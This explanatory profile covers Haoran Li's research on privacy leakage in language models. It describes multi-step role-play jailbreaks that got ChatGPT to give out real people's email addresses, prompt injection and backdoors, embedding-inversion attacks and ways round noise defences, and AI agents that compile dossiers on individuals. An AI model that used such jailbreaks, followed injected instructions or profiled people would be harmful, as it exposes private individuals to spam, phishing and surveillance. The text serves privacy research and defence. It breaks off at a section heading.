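# Haoran Li on jailbreaking ChatGPT for personal information and on privacy leakage in language models

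## Haoran Li and the ways a language model can leak personal information

Haoran Li is a computer scientist who studies how language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, leak personal information, meaning data tied to an identifiable living person, such as an email address or a phone number. Li's best-known paper, "Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT" (2023), examines what OpenAI's chatbot and Microsoft's New Bing would disclose about real people. Li earned a bachelor's degree at the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology (HKUST) in 2020 and a doctorate there in January 2025 under Yangqiu Song, then stayed on as a postdoctoral researcher. Song lists the thesis title as "Enhancing Trustworthiness in Large Language Models: Perspectives on Privacy and Safety". Li also reports internships at ByteDance in 2022 and at the Chinese AI company MiniMax in 2024.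 Li's first paper, from an undergraduate project, was on generating dance videos from music.

Li may since have moved to Beijing. *ContextLens* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) listed Beihang University first among Li's affiliations and HKUST second in April 2026, and the version published that July keeps the same order. Neither version gives a job title. The name is common, and dblp, an online bibliography of computer science, distinguishes at least ten researchers called Haoran Li. In August 2024 it appeared to mix this Li's papers with those of a namesake at Peking University who had also written with Song, so having Song, Li's supervisor, as a co-author does not prove that a paper is this Li's. Li's views on privacy are known from the papers, nearly all of which are joint work, so the views are also the co-authors'.

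The broadest of the papers is *Privacy in Large Language Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a survey of more than 200 works on how attackers get private data out of language models and how developers try to stop them. The latest version is a draft dated August 2024.

### How personal information gets in, and how it gets out

A language model is trained by predicting text. It receives the start of a passage and computes a probability for every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The training program then adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Developers repeat this over a huge amount of internet text, some of which contains names, addresses and phone numbers that nobody meant to include.

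Most of what a model learns this way is general, such as grammar or common facts. But models also retain some specific training text and can later reproduce it, which researchers call memorisation. Suppose a village club's web page reads "To book the hall, ring Marta Quell on", followed by a number. A model that has memorised the page will continue those words with the right number.

Language models receive more personal information after this first round of training. A hospital or bank may fine-tune a model (train it further) on its own records. Users also tell chatbots private things, and operators usually store those conversations for a time. Even if an operator removes the names, someone may be able to identify a user by combining individually harmless details from several conversations.

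A language model can leak personal information most obviously through its written answers. Data extraction means querying a model to make it output private text from its training data. Researchers first showed this on GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. Given the exact words that preceded an email address or phone number in the training text, GPT-2 sometimes completed them with that address or number. The attacker needs only the access an ordinary user has, which is why Li and colleagues call this the most practical and impactful way to get sensitive training data.

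Developers trained later chatbots to refuse such requests. A jailbreak is input written to make a model answer a request it was trained to refuse, such as a role-play script in which the model plays an assistant that is allowed to do anything. The survey adopts a two-part explanation of why jailbreaks work. First, a model's training to follow instructions can conflict with its safety training, and sometimes the model follows the instructions. Second, safety training covers fewer kinds of input than the rest of training, so a model may answer a request written in a less common language, or with its sensitive word drawn in keyboard characters, even though it would refuse the same request in plain English.

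Membership inference is working out whether a given record was in a model's training data. For example, an attacker who already has a patient's note could test whether a clinic's model was trained on it, which would reveal that the person was a patient there. Attackers usually rely on the model's confidence, because a model tends to assign higher probability to text it was trained on than to similar text it was not. One method compares the model's score for the note with its scores for slightly altered copies. Attackers can also use confidence to check the results of data extraction, since a phone number that a model produces with high confidence is more likely to come from the training data than to be invented.

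Models can also leak information through embeddings, the lists of numbers they use to represent pieces of text. "My knee hurts since the operation" and "joint pain after surgery" have similar embeddings despite their different wording. Search systems use this similarity by storing documents as embeddings in a vector database. An attacker who obtains these seemingly anonymous numbers can train a second program to predict facts about the original text (attribute inference) or to reconstruct the text (embedding inversion), an attack Li helped develop.

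A model can also leak personal information through the tools and documents connected to it, even if that information was never in its training data. A chatbot with a search engine can look people up, and one connected to a company's files can read them. These connections also make prompt injection possible, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the model will read. For example, a web page might contain an instruction to ignore the user and send the contents of an inbox elsewhere. Models have trouble distinguishing such instructions from genuine ones.

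### Attacks sorted by what the attacker can reach

Li and colleagues group the attacks by what the attacker must be able to see or change. The table lists the main attacks and the defences the survey discusses for each.

| What the attacker has | Attack | What the attacker gains | Defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control of some training data, or of a model that others will download | Backdoor | A secret trigger that makes the model produce a chosen output | Finding poisoned examples by their odd wording or by how they cluster; stopping training early |
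| Ordinary use of the model | Data extraction, including jailbreaks | Text from the training data | Deleting facts from the model's weights; training it to refuse; filtering its output |
| Ordinary use of the model | Prompt extraction | The operator's hidden instructions | No separate defence |
| A way to place text in the model's input | Prompt injection | Control over what the model does | Reminders of the original task; markers around outside data; signed instructions |
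| The model's confidence in a given text, and similar data | Membership inference | Whether a record was in the training data | Differential privacy |
| Embeddings, and similar data | Attribute inference, embedding inversion | Facts about a text, or the text itself | Differential privacy |
| Gradients, and similar data | Gradient leakage | Text that a participant used in training | Differential privacy |

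The gradient in the last row is the set of corrections that the training program computes from a batch of text. Gradients matter in federated learning, where several organisations train one model together and each sends gradients, rather than its data, to a central server.

Sorting attacks by the access they need helps defenders because each row lists something they could restrict. A company that keeps embeddings on its own servers faces little risk of outsiders inverting them, but a company that sells a chatbot has to let users see its answers. But the sorting mixes privacy with security in general. Much of the work under backdoors and jailbreaks concerns insecure code or dangerous instructions, and success there is weak evidence of how easily an attacker could extract a phone number from a model.

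### The defences

Differential privacy recurs in the table because it limits what any attack can learn about one record, whatever the attacker's method. It is a mathematical limit, set by a parameter epsilon (ε), on how much one record can change a trained model. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, let D and D′ be two datasets that differ in at most one record, and let O be any set of possible results. Then M is differentially private if

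Pr[M(D) ∈ O] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ O] + δ

where δ is a small allowance for cases in which the limit fails. Suppose that a model trained without Marta Quell's record would hit on the right phone number by chance once in a million tries, and take δ as zero. With ε = 1, adding the record can raise that to at most 2.7 in a million. With ε = 8 the ceiling is about 3 in a thousand, which is far less comforting. The limit also covers one record at a time. If the number stands in ten records, the factor for ε = 1 is no longer e but e^10, about 22,000.

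Developers mostly use an algorithm called DPSGD, which adds random noise to the gradients during training. The noise hides the influence of any single example, but also some of what the model was supposed to learn. Li and colleagues report that some differentially private models perform nearly as well as ordinary ones on simple classification tasks, but that most lose a good deal of quality on complicated tasks.

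Cryptography addresses a different problem, which is how a user can get an answer without showing the operator the question. With homomorphic encryption, a server computes on encrypted data and the user decrypts the result. With secure multi-party computation, several parties compute a function of their combined inputs while keeping their own inputs secret. Both are slow, especially for the steps in a model that go beyond addition and multiplication. Some researchers replace those steps with simpler approximations, which can reduce accuracy and require retraining. Others leave the model unchanged and design faster protocols, with more modest gains. None of these methods prevents a model from outputting a memorised address, because the encryption protects the conversation but doesn't remove what the model has memorised.

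Federated learning is meant to avoid pooling private data, but the survey reports that simple versions can still leak it. Several teams have reconstructed participants' sentences from the gradients alone. Adding differential privacy helps, but again lowers quality.

Unlearning aims to remove chosen knowledge from a model after training. Li and colleagues cite a result in which it cut the success rate of jailbreaks on Vicuna-7B, a small open model, from 82.6% to 7.7%. That experiment removed harmful knowledge. Removing personal information is harder, because there are far more people than kinds of dangerous instruction. Their survey also describes work on deleting memorised facts by editing the model's weights directly. The researchers tested their deletions by looking for traces of the fact in the model's internal states and by asking for it again in other words.

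### What the survey found missing, and what has dated

In their survey, Li and colleagues criticize their own field's attacks for relying on unrealistic assumptions. Attacks work better with more access, but real attackers seldom have it and can rarely observe or influence a company's whole training process. Attacks on embeddings and gradients are realistic in only a few settings, chiefly vector databases and federated learning. Many attacks also assume that the attacker has a dataset much like the victim's, which may not hold in general. Differential privacy, a defense, guards against a more powerful adversary than is likely to appear, and this protection reduces quality. Li and colleagues therefore recommend testing defenses with actual attacks. They cite PrivLM-Bench, a test suite by Li's group, on which real attacks performed far worse than defenders had assumed.

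It names prompt injection as another gap, where new attacks are appearing faster than defences. Li has since adapted attackers' techniques into defences and tested ways to detect and remove injected instructions. Li has also co-developed a method of removing backdoors from a model without needing a clean copy for comparison.

The question of what counts as private shaped Li's later work more than any other research gap. Commercial tools blank out names, places and numbers. This spoils a novelist's story by removing a character's invented address, and it prevents a useful answer when someone asks for nearby restaurants. A long conversation can also identify a person even if no single message contains anything a filter would catch. Li and colleagues call for systems that judge a disclosure by its context, and for research into how the sense of privacy varies with social norms, religion and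 law.

Parts of the survey are dated. It presents GPT-4, Claude 2 and Llama 2 as leading models, and all three are now several generations old. Much of its evidence on differential privacy comes from BERT and GPT-2, which were small even then, so its findings on lost quality need to be retested on current models. The larger change is in how people use the models. *SoK* (2025), a later survey, notes that most earlier surveys concentrate on training data and overlook users' interactions and newer capabilities. It puts agents, which are models that act through tools, in a separate category. Li and colleagues cover users' data and mention agents, but only in passing. *Beyond Data Privacy* (2025) goes further and urges researchers to study the systems built around models, including how attackers use them to run sophisticated privacy attacks on a large scale. Li and colleagues' classification by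 access has no row for an attacker who uses the model as a tool against other people, although their introduction describes how someone with partial details of a victim could use the New Bing to find the rest.

Newer models still memorise their training data. In their December 2025 tutorial, *Data Privacy in the Age of AI and Generative LLMs*, Liu and Xiong (2025) said that larger models memorise more of their data, and cited experiments that extracted training text from models already in commercial use.

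## Extracting personal information from ChatGPT and the New Bing

Before 2023, most research on data extraction used versions of GPT-2. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, was a harder target. It was much larger, OpenAI had trained it to refuse requests for private information, and outsiders could not inspect its weights or training data. In *Multi-step Jailbreaking Privacy Attacks on ChatGPT*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2023) asked whether such a chatbot would still give out real people's contact details, and whether connecting a chatbot to a search engine added further risk. They tested the March 2023 version of ChatGPT and, from 20 March to 10 May, the New Bing, Microsoft's search chatbot. Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT over privacy concerns that spring.

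### How the ChatGPT experiment worked

The researchers needed names for which they already knew the right answers, so they took them from two public sources. The first, the Enron Email Dataset, holds about half a million messages from some 150 employees of Enron, an American energy company that collapsed in 2001. Several popular websites host copies, so Li and colleagues thought OpenAI had probably trained on them, but they could not check. The second source was university web pages, where computer science professors publish their work email addresses and office phone numbers.

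Li and colleagues selected 100 people from the Enron messages with addresses at enron.com, which they called frequent, and 100 with addresses at other domains, which they called infrequent. They removed 12 invalid addresses from the frequent group, leaving 88. They also collected 300 phone numbers from the text of the messages. In addition, they gathered 50 email addresses and 50 phone numbers of professors.

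The researchers had the same access as any paying customer. Their script sent text to ChatGPT and received text back, but not the probabilities the model assigned to it. The script started a new conversation for each name.

Li and colleagues compared several ways of asking for an address. The first gave a name and asked for the address directly, as in the GPT-2 studies. The second put a role-play jailbreak before the same request. ChatGPT sometimes refused even then, so they devised the multi-step jailbreak of the paper's title. It spreads the role-play over a short staged conversation and ends by inviting the model to guess if it does not know the address or has ethical objections to giving it. Finally, they ran the multi-step version five times for each name and chose one answer, either by majority vote or by giving ChatGPT the candidates as a multiple-choice question.

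### What ChatGPT gave out

The table shows the results for email addresses. "Offered" counts the names for which ChatGPT produced anything in the form of an address.

| Request | Enron, offered (of 88) | Enron, correct | Accuracy | Hit@5 | Professors, offered (of 50) | Professors, correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 0 | 0 | 0% | 7.95% | 1 | 0 |
| Role-play jailbreak | 46 | 26 | 29.55% | 61.36% | 10 | 2 |
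| Multi-step jailbreak | 85 | 37 | 42.04% | 79.55% | 48 | 2 |
| Multi-step, multiple choice | 83 | 51 | 57.95% | 78.41% | 44 | 2 |
| Multi-step, majority vote | 83 | 52 | 59.09% | 78.41% | 44 | 2 |

Accuracy is the share of all 88 names for which the final answer was right. Hit@5 is the share for which at least one of five answers was right. If ChatGPT gave four wrong addresses for Marta Quell and then the right one, that would count as a hit. Someone looking for Quell's address would not know which of the five was right, but a spammer could write to all of them.

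Li and colleagues state that earlier attacks (direct requests) "cannot extract any personal information from ChatGPT". Their Hit@5 figure of 7.95% contradicts this, since it means direct requests succeeded for seven of the 88 people. If every attempt had the same chance of success, that chance would be about 1.6%, and a single round of 88 requests would extract nothing roughly one time in four. The zero success rate for single answers may therefore be partly luck. Safety training made direct requests very inefficient but did not stop them altogether.

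The multi-step jailbreak worked mainly by overcoming ChatGPT's refusals, but the answers it produced were often wrong. Under the role-play jailbreak, ChatGPT gave 46 Enron addresses, of which 26 (57%) were correct. Under the multi-step jailbreak, it answered for almost everyone, but only 37 of the 85 addresses (44%) were correct. For the professors, the number of answers rose from 10 to 48, while the number of correct ones stayed at two. Hit@5 for the professors was 14% under both jailbreaks.

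The attack failed on email addresses outside enron.com. The multi-step jailbreak produced 97 answers for the 100 infrequent addresses, all wrong, and five attempts per name did no better. It also produced no complete phone number for Enron staff or professors. Li and colleagues therefore counted partial matches of at least six digits in a row, and found 12 among the 300 Enron numbers with the role-play jailbreak and 8 with the multi-step one. In American numbers those digits are usually the area code and exchange, which people in the same office often share. Such a match therefore reveals little about the person, and leaves 10,000 possibilities for the last four digits.

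### Recall or guesswork

From these results, Li and colleagues concluded that ChatGPT memorises some personal information. The Enron addresses are weak evidence for this because most follow the pattern firstname.lastname@enron.com, so anyone who knew the pattern and an employee's name could work out the address without having seen it. Li and colleagues also explicitly asked for guesses in the multi-step jailbreak. They acknowledge in their limitations section that success with such addresses does not necessarily mean that a model has memorised them or tends to leak them.

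Voting raised accuracy by 17 percentage points, which Li and colleagues read as a further sign of memorisation, but a model that applies a rule will also give the same answer repeatedly. The failure on infrequent addresses is consistent with guesswork, since no single rule produces addresses at many different domains, but it is equally consistent with memorisation, since models retain text better the more often it occurs in their training data. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations because the frequent addresses were also the predictable ones.

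As a baseline, the researchers could have applied the rule to all 88 names without a language model and counted the correct results. If the rule alone had got 52 right, ChatGPT's 52 would be no evidence of recall. A sharper test would use only employees whose addresses break the rule, for instance with a nickname or an unexpected initial, because a model could recall those but would rarely guess them. Researchers could also ask about invented employees and see whether the model answers as readily. Li and colleagues report none of these comparisons.

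Li and colleagues tried the multi-step jailbreak on three small open models, with one answer per name. Vicuna-7B gave addresses for 59 of the 88 Enron names and got 3 right. Llama 2's 7B chat model got 8 right out of 28, and Guanaco-7B got none right out of 3. Evidently, not every model can guess these addresses well. ChatGPT may just have learned Enron's address format, which is information about the company and not about any one employee.

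The paper's better evidence for memorisation is in an appendix. Li and colleagues took 50 emails by one Enron sender and asked ChatGPT for the text of each, giving it details such as the two addresses, the date, the subject line and the message's ID number. This mostly failed. The multi-step jailbreak recovered on average about 12% of the words in the original email, barely more than a direct request did, and the ID number helped little, though it is unique to each message. But ChatGPT reproduced most of the text of some short emails and one long email word for word. It could not have done this with a rule for forming addresses, and, unlike in the attacks on GPT-2, the researchers had not supplied the preceding words of the email. The long email is strong evidence that OpenAI trained ChatGPT on Enron messages, but it does not show how many of the 52 addresses the model had memorised.

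### The New Bing

The New Bing gave out personal information without a jailbreak. When asked directly, it gave the correct email address for 47 of the 50 professors and the correct phone number for 24. It also found 17 of 20 frequent Enron email addresses and 3 of 20 infrequent ones.

Li and colleagues attribute this to the search engine. ChatGPT alone had recovered 2 of the same 50 professors' email addresses. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers did not know which version of the model the New Bing was running. But they also compared the New Bing's answers with ordinary Bing results and found that both led to much the same websites. For professors, the New Bing found their own pages and read the addresses there. One professor had written "[at]" in place of the @ sign to defeat programs that harvest addresses, and the New Bing restored the normal format on request. A model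 working from memory would not have needed the page, and would have done far worse on phone numbers, as ChatGPT did.

The researchers also asked for lists of email addresses, naming only an organisation or an email domain. All 21 addresses that the New Bing listed for Enron were correct, as were 14 of 21 for two universities and 3 of 10 for other domains in the Enron data. Better-known academics were more likely to appear correctly, and longer lists contained more repeats and errors.

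All of this information was already public, but public data can still do harm in a new setting, and the New Bing made it easier to collect. Li and colleagues point out that a simple script could repeat such requests and gather addresses for spam or phishing. They typed their own queries by hand and did not measure how much time the chatbot saved over an ordinary search.

### The authors' views on harm, law and defences

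Li and colleagues credit OpenAI with making direct requests for personal information largely useless, and they acknowledge that their own success rates are "not exceedingly high". They still regard any leak as serious. They blacked out the personal details in their published examples and did not release the professors' data.

Li and colleagues are inconsistent about the law. In the introduction, they write that training a commercial model on extensive personal data, without notice or consent, has no legal basis under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). In an appendix, they write that it is hard to determine whether such collection is lawful, but that people at least have a right to opt out under the GDPR and California's privacy law. The appendix's caution is better, because the GDPR recognises grounds other than consent, including a company's legitimate interests.

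Li and colleagues advise developers to anonymise training data or leave personal information out of it, to use a separate model to detect and reject harmful requests, and to check answers before users see them. They doubt that safety training alone can be enough, because it conflicts with the training to follow instructions. Cleaning the training data would reduce memorisation but would not have prevented leaks from the New Bing, which took its answers from live web pages. For individuals, they recommend keeping private details off the internet, restricting who can see social media posts, and using different names on different sites.

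Their main worry about the New Bing was that, beyond revealing contact details, a chatbot that can search and summarise might combine unrelated sources into a profile of one person, even when each source is anonymous. They cite New York City's anonymised taxi records, from which people could work out where celebrities lived, how they tipped, and who the drivers were. In the 2023 experiments, they did not test whether the New Bing could build such profiles.

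### Memorisation since 2023

Later in 2023, Nasr and colleagues, a team from Google DeepMind and several universities, published *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*. They spent about $200 on queries to ChatGPT and recovered more than 10,000 distinct passages of training text, some of which contained real people's contact details. They compared ChatGPT's output with a huge collection of web text and counted only long, exact matches, which ruled out lucky guesses in a way that the Enron addresses could not. Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) found in *PIG* that jailbreaks could still extract personal information from newer models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5.

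In *AGENTDOXX*, Wen and Li (2026) tested whether models could name the person behind an anonymised interview. (This Li is Tianshi Li of Northeastern University.) They had a model write 822 fictional interviews about using AI at work, each based on public web pages about a real person who had taken questions on Reddit. They then removed names and other direct identifiers and asked 15 configurations of current models to identify the speaker. The five best, all with web search, succeeded in 47 to 48% of cases.

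Wen and Li also ran four models without search, which isolates what the models had retained from training. Three open models, Kimi K3, GLM-5.3 Flash and DeepSeek-V4 Flash, still identified 15 to 28% of the speakers, and the older GPT-4.1 Mini identified 2.8%. Rule-based guessing is a much less plausible explanation here than it was for Enron, because no formula turns a description of someone's career into a name. But the models were identifying people rather than reproducing private text, and everyone in the sample had sought some public attention. Wen and Li warn against reading the figures as the risk to an average person.

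Kimi K3 also combined memory with search. In about half of the correct identifications where it searched for the person by name, it did so before any search result could have supplied the name. When Wen and Li repeated those cases with search switched off, the model still got 81% right. Blocking web access would therefore leave much of the problem unsolved.

Some of their tests are relevant to the defences that Li and colleagues proposed. They used software to mask names, places and similar details in 143 interviews that at least one model had solved, and at least one model could still solve 85.3% of them. An instruction to protect privacy worked better, cutting average accuracy from 75.1% to 21.6%. But in 37% of the cases where a model withheld the name, it had already found the name during its search, so a filter that checks only the final answer would pass those cases as safe.

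### From looking up an address to compiling a dossier

The worry about profiling has remained more relevant than the jailbreak. In *AI Agents Enable Mass Profiling*, Paleka, Lermen and colleagues (2026) built an agent that investigates a person using only sources anyone can query online, and tested it on consenting volunteers. In one case, it worked out a home address from a family's email domain, which encoded the street and house number. In another, it combined the dates of two relationships and exposed an affair the volunteer had thought was well hidden.

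The agent starts from a name and enough detail to rule out namesakes. According to Antipov (2026), in *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается*, its sources included commercial databases and services that search past data leaks, which goes well beyond what the New Bing did. It compiled dossiers on about 140 people for roughly $100 each, and 89 of those people reviewed the results in full. They rated the accuracy 8.2 out of 10 on average, and their median estimate was that a person would need 30 hours to do the same work.

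Paleka and colleagues also measured how much effort the agent saved, which the 2023 study had not done. They gave the agent and three hired professional investigators 88 questions about seven volunteers. The investigators answered 55% correctly in about four hours, at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent matched their accuracy for $16 and reached 78% when it could spend $70. The sample was small, and the investigators had to work online, without the interviews and visits they normally rely on. Even so, the comparison supports the paper's central argument that ordinary people's privacy has depended largely on the cost of investigating them.

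Almost 97% of the volunteers also found at least one mistake in the dossiers, and in a close check of 20 dossiers, about 3% of the statements were classed as false. The agent mistook a family's cat, which had a Facebook page, for a volunteer's sister, and it wrongly cast doubt on another volunteer's professional achievements. The New Bing's errors in 2023 were mostly wrong addresses. A false accusation in a long, mostly accurate report is more dangerous because a reader has little reason to doubt it.

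Location records like the taxi data are at risk too. *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification* (Thees, Müller and Templ, 2026) describes AI agents as an emerging and scalable threat to the privacy of such data, which commercial brokers collect in fine detail. Using different names on different sites also protects people less than it used to. The Decoder's *AI can link fake online names to real identities in minutes* covers an experiment in matching pseudonymous accounts to people. The researchers extrapolate that the attack could still succeed in roughly 35 to 45% of cases with a million candidates.

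Paleka and colleagues did not release their agent. According to 爱范儿's *AI 已经能「开盒」所有人* (2026), they want AI companies to treat intrusive investigations of ordinary people as serious misuse and to test new models for it before release, as the companies already do for hacking.

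## Recovering private text from a model's internal vectors, and testing the defences

The attacks on ChatGPT and the New Bing relied on what the chatbots wrote. Before replying, a chatbot also turns every message into vectors, or lists of numbers, which can reveal private information about the speaker. Li studied this kind of leak a year before the ChatGPT paper, then reconstructed whole sentences from such vectors, and later tested whether differential privacy stops this and other attacks.

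### Reading a speaker's persona from hidden states

A language model processes text in layers, and each layer computes a vector, called a hidden state, for every token. Li, Song and Fan (2022), in *You Don't Know My Favorite Color*, used the last layer's hidden state at the end of each message as the message's embedding and asked how much it reveals about the speaker.

The researchers fine-tuned a version of GPT-2 on PersonaChat, a public collection of about 11,000 small-talk conversations in which each speaker plays an assigned persona made up of short statements such as "I am a vegan". They matched 32,147 messages to the statements they expressed, which gave 4,332 possible labels.

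The attacker in this study has labelled conversations of the same kind. They can send messages to the chatbot and collect the resulting vectors, but cannot see or change its weights. The attacker uses the vectors and labels to train a small two-layer neural network to predict the persona from the vector. The network predicted the correct persona 37.59% of the time on new conversations, compared with 0.72% for always guessing the most common persona. The correct persona was among its ten best guesses 72.76% of the time.

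In many of the published successes, the attack recovers something the speaker had just said. In one example, the speaker mentioned working for "IBM in Chicago", and the classifier picked the matching statement. The attack therefore matters most when a system sends or stores vectors without the text, since an operator who can read the messages does not need the attack.

### Training the chatbot to hide the persona

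The defence trains the chatbot alongside a mock attacker with the same two-layer design as the real one. Let f(u) be the vector for a message u, s the speaker's true persona, C the number of personas, and A(k | f(u)) the probability that the mock attacker assigns to persona k.

The first added loss uses KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here the target is the uniform distribution, in which every persona is equally likely:

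D_KL(uniform ‖ A) = −(1/C) × Σₖ log[C × A(k | f(u))]

This loss is zero when the mock attacker gives every option equal probability, and it grows as the attacker becomes more certain. Reducing it pushes the chatbot towards vectors that leave the attacker uncertain. Li and colleagues then simplify the formula by dropping the logarithm, but the printed result cannot work. The probabilities always sum to one, so the simplified loss is a constant and the chatbot cannot learn from it. The loss did change their results, so their code presumably kept the logarithm.

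The second loss targets mutual information, which is how much the vector tells an observer about the persona. That quantity is hard to compute, so the researchers replaced it with a contest:

min over f, max over A: E[log A(s | f(u))]

Here E is the average over messages. Training adjusts the mock attacker to raise the probability it gives the true persona, and the chatbot to lower it. The full objective adds this adversarial loss and the KL loss to the ordinary loss for predicting the next word, with the KL loss weighted ten times as heavily as the adversarial loss.

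The researchers then froze the chatbot and trained a fresh attacker on its new vectors. Accuracy fell to 0.53%. The mutual information loss achieved this on its own, while the KL loss alone left accuracy at 14.43%. Adding the KL loss made the wrong answers somewhat more varied. Without it, 99.84% of the attacker's guesses were the same persona, "My favorite color is blue", compared with 81.87% when both losses were used.

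A score of 0.53% is below what an attacker would get by always naming the most common persona, so the classifier had trained badly. The score is weaker evidence for the defence than it looks, because this classifier had the same design as the one the chatbot was trained against, and another might still find something in the vectors. In a harder test, the researchers grouped the personas into eight topics, such as jobs and pets, and withheld three of the topics from the defender. The defence cut accuracy from 72.37% to 30.26%, but always guessing the most common topic would have scored 22.67%, so some information about the speaker evidently remained.

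Li and colleagues report almost no harm to the chatbot's replies. The replies' variety and their similarity in meaning to the human replies hardly changed. But perplexity, which measures how poorly a model predicts the actual next word, rose from 14.8 to 19.7, and a score for matching four-word sequences fell from 0.0123 to 0.0105. The researchers did not ask people to rate the replies, so their claim of almost no harm seems overstated.

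### Writing out a sentence from its embedding

A persona classifier can only assign labels from a prepared list. Embedding inversion recovers the text itself, but earlier attacks returned only unordered sets of words, which cannot distinguish "Alice likes Bob" from "Bob likes Alice". In practice, these sets were mostly words like "the" and "my".

Li, Xu and Song (2023), in *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect*, turned inversion into a text-generation task. Their generative embedding inversion attack (GEIA) works as follows:

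1. The attacker gathers sentences similar to the victim's and sends them to the embedding model, which returns one vector for each.
2. If necessary, an extra layer converts the vector to the size that the attacker's own text generator uses for a token. The generator has the design of GPT-2 but starts untrained.
3. The generator receives the vector in the position before the first word, followed by the words of the sentence, and learns to predict each word from everything before it.
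4. Given only a stolen vector, the generator produces a first word, adds it to its input, and continues until it produces an end marker.

For a sentence x with words w₀ to wₙ₋₁ and embedding f(x), training minimises

L = −Σᵢ log Pr(wᵢ | f(x), w₀, …, wᵢ₋₁)

The training loss is the usual one for a language model, with the embedding added to the context. The victim's embedding model never changes. Training took about seven hours on two consumer graphics cards.

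The table shows results for one of the five embedding models the researchers attacked. The middle column lists some of the words that the better of the two earlier methods returned.

| Original | Earlier attack | GEIA |
|---|---|---|
| I love playing the cello! It relaxes me! | i, to, is, it, do, like, love | I love playing the cello! It is so relaxing! |
| Nope, my hobbies are singing, running and cooking. | i, a, to, is, do, like, am | No. My hobbies are running and singing. |
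| What was Fresno's population in 2010? | the, was, were, city, 2010, population | What was the population of Tucson in 2010? |

On PersonaChat, GEIA had an F1 score of 53 to 63%, depending on the embedding model, while the better earlier attack scored 36 to 41%. F1 combines the share of an attack's words that were right with the share of the original words it found. The difference was larger for named entities, such as people and places. GEIA recovered 28 to 56% of them, and the earlier attacks recovered less than 1%. GEIA reproduced 13 to 19% of sentences exactly, apart from punctuation.

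GEIA did much worse on QNLI, a dataset of questions and sentences based on Wikipedia, where F1 was 34 to 37% and it recovered fewer than 1% of sentences exactly. QNLI contains 46,567 different named entities, against 1,425 in PersonaChat. The typical failure was to get the name wrong, and the name is often the part that matters for privacy. On the Fresno question, GEIA found the topic and the year but named the wrong city in seven of ten attempts.

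Unlike the ChatGPT study, this one measured how much text a model could guess without the embeddings. The researchers fine-tuned another GPT-2 on the same conversations and gave it the first word of each message and everything said earlier, but no embedding. It recovered about 23% of the original words, while GEIA recovered 60 to 72%, so most of GEIA's success must have come from the embeddings.

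The attack needs plenty of similar text to train on. With about 67,000 short training sentences from a sentiment dataset, GEIA mostly repeated meaningless words and did worse than the older method. Tragoudaras, Aslanidis and colleagues (2025), in *Information Leakage of Sentence Embeddings via Generative Embedding Inversion Attacks*, independently repeated the main experiments and got GEIA scores within about 1 to 2% of the originals. The older attacks did better in their experiments than Li and colleagues had reported, so GEIA's lead may be smaller than it first appeared.

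### Inversion in 2025 and 2026

Later in 2023, Morris and colleagues introduced vec2text, which adds a correction step. One model drafts a sentence from the vector. The program then embeds the draft and compares the result with the stolen vector, and a second model rewrites the draft to reduce the difference. In its strongest setting, vec2text recovered 92% of 32-token texts exactly.

In *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?*, Elaasar and Lopes (2026) applied it to commercial embedding models from OpenAI and Mistral, using texts of 60 to 80 characters. Ignoring capitals and surrounding spaces, they recovered 47.4% of health-related prompts exactly from OpenAI's embeddings and 31.6% from Mistral's. For general instructions the figures were 24.5% and 18.5%, and for Wikipedia passages they were 14.4% and 9.9%. The health prompts were not patient records, and many may have followed stock patterns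 such as "What are the symptoms of". Elaasar and Lopes did not test how much of the text could be guessed without the embeddings.

Their attack required millions of training passages and about 60 hours on five graphics cards for OpenAI's model. Other attacks need much less:

- *ALGEN* (2025) describes training a generator on public text with the attacker's own embedding model, then learning a simple conversion from the victim's vectors to the attacker's. One example is enough for partial success, and about 1,000 give the best results.
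- *Transferable Embedding Inversion Attack* (2024) uses leaked pairs of texts and vectors to build a substitute for the victim's model, so the attacker never has to query the real one.
- Zhang, Morris and Shmatikov (2025), in *Universal Zero-shot Embedding Inversion*, search for text whose embedding matches the target, with no training specific to the embedding model and relatively few queries. Their method recovers the main meaning more reliably than the wording.

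According to *Embedding Inference Attack* (2026), all the reconstruction attacks it compares need either access to the embedding model or a set of leaked texts with their vectors. Recovering text is much harder for an attacker who has only the vectors and does not know which model made them.

### Which defences hold

The common defence is to add random noise to each vector. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 seriously weakens vec2text but hardly affects searches. *Denoising-Aware Inversion* (Wang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) showed that much of this protection depended on the attacker not accounting for the noise.

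Vec2text fails here because it compares the stolen vector with the embedding of its own draft, and both contain noise. As the draft improves, noise makes up more of the remaining difference and makes the corrections less reliable. Wang and colleagues therefore trained a separate model to clean the vectors first. They needed no clean vectors for training, because an attacker who knows the type and size of the noise can estimate the cleaning error from noisy vectors alone. Ten repeated queries are enough to estimate the size of the noise to within about 1%.

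They measured success with BLEU, a score from 0 to 1 for overlap in short word sequences. On one embedding model, vec2text scored 0.63 without noise. With noise it scored 0.19, even after training on noisy vectors, and cleaning the vectors raised the score to 0.49. With twice the noise, the new attack still scored 0.40. More noise would eventually stop it, but *Shadow Queries for Private Retrieval in Vector Databases* (2026) notes that search works well only with very small changes to the vectors.

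The same paper describes a defence that multiplies every vector by a secret factor. If that factor is a single positive number, it offers little protection, because an attacker can remove it by rescaling each vector to length one, which leaves the direction unchanged. Newer defences choose the noise more carefully. *Concept-Aware Privacy Mechanisms for Defending Embedding Inversion Attacks* (2026) focuses on hiding sensitive words while keeping the vectors useful. *TextCrafter* (2025) looks for a small change to the vector that makes an attacker's reconstruction less like the original. Because that change is chosen with a particular attacker in mind, it may not work against others.

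The safest course is to treat embeddings like the original text. Elaasar and Lopes recommend restricting access to them and limiting how long they are kept, based on how sensitive the source text is. These controls stop most attackers from getting the vectors, though they do not make inversion harder.

### PrivLM-Bench: attacking models that have a formal guarantee

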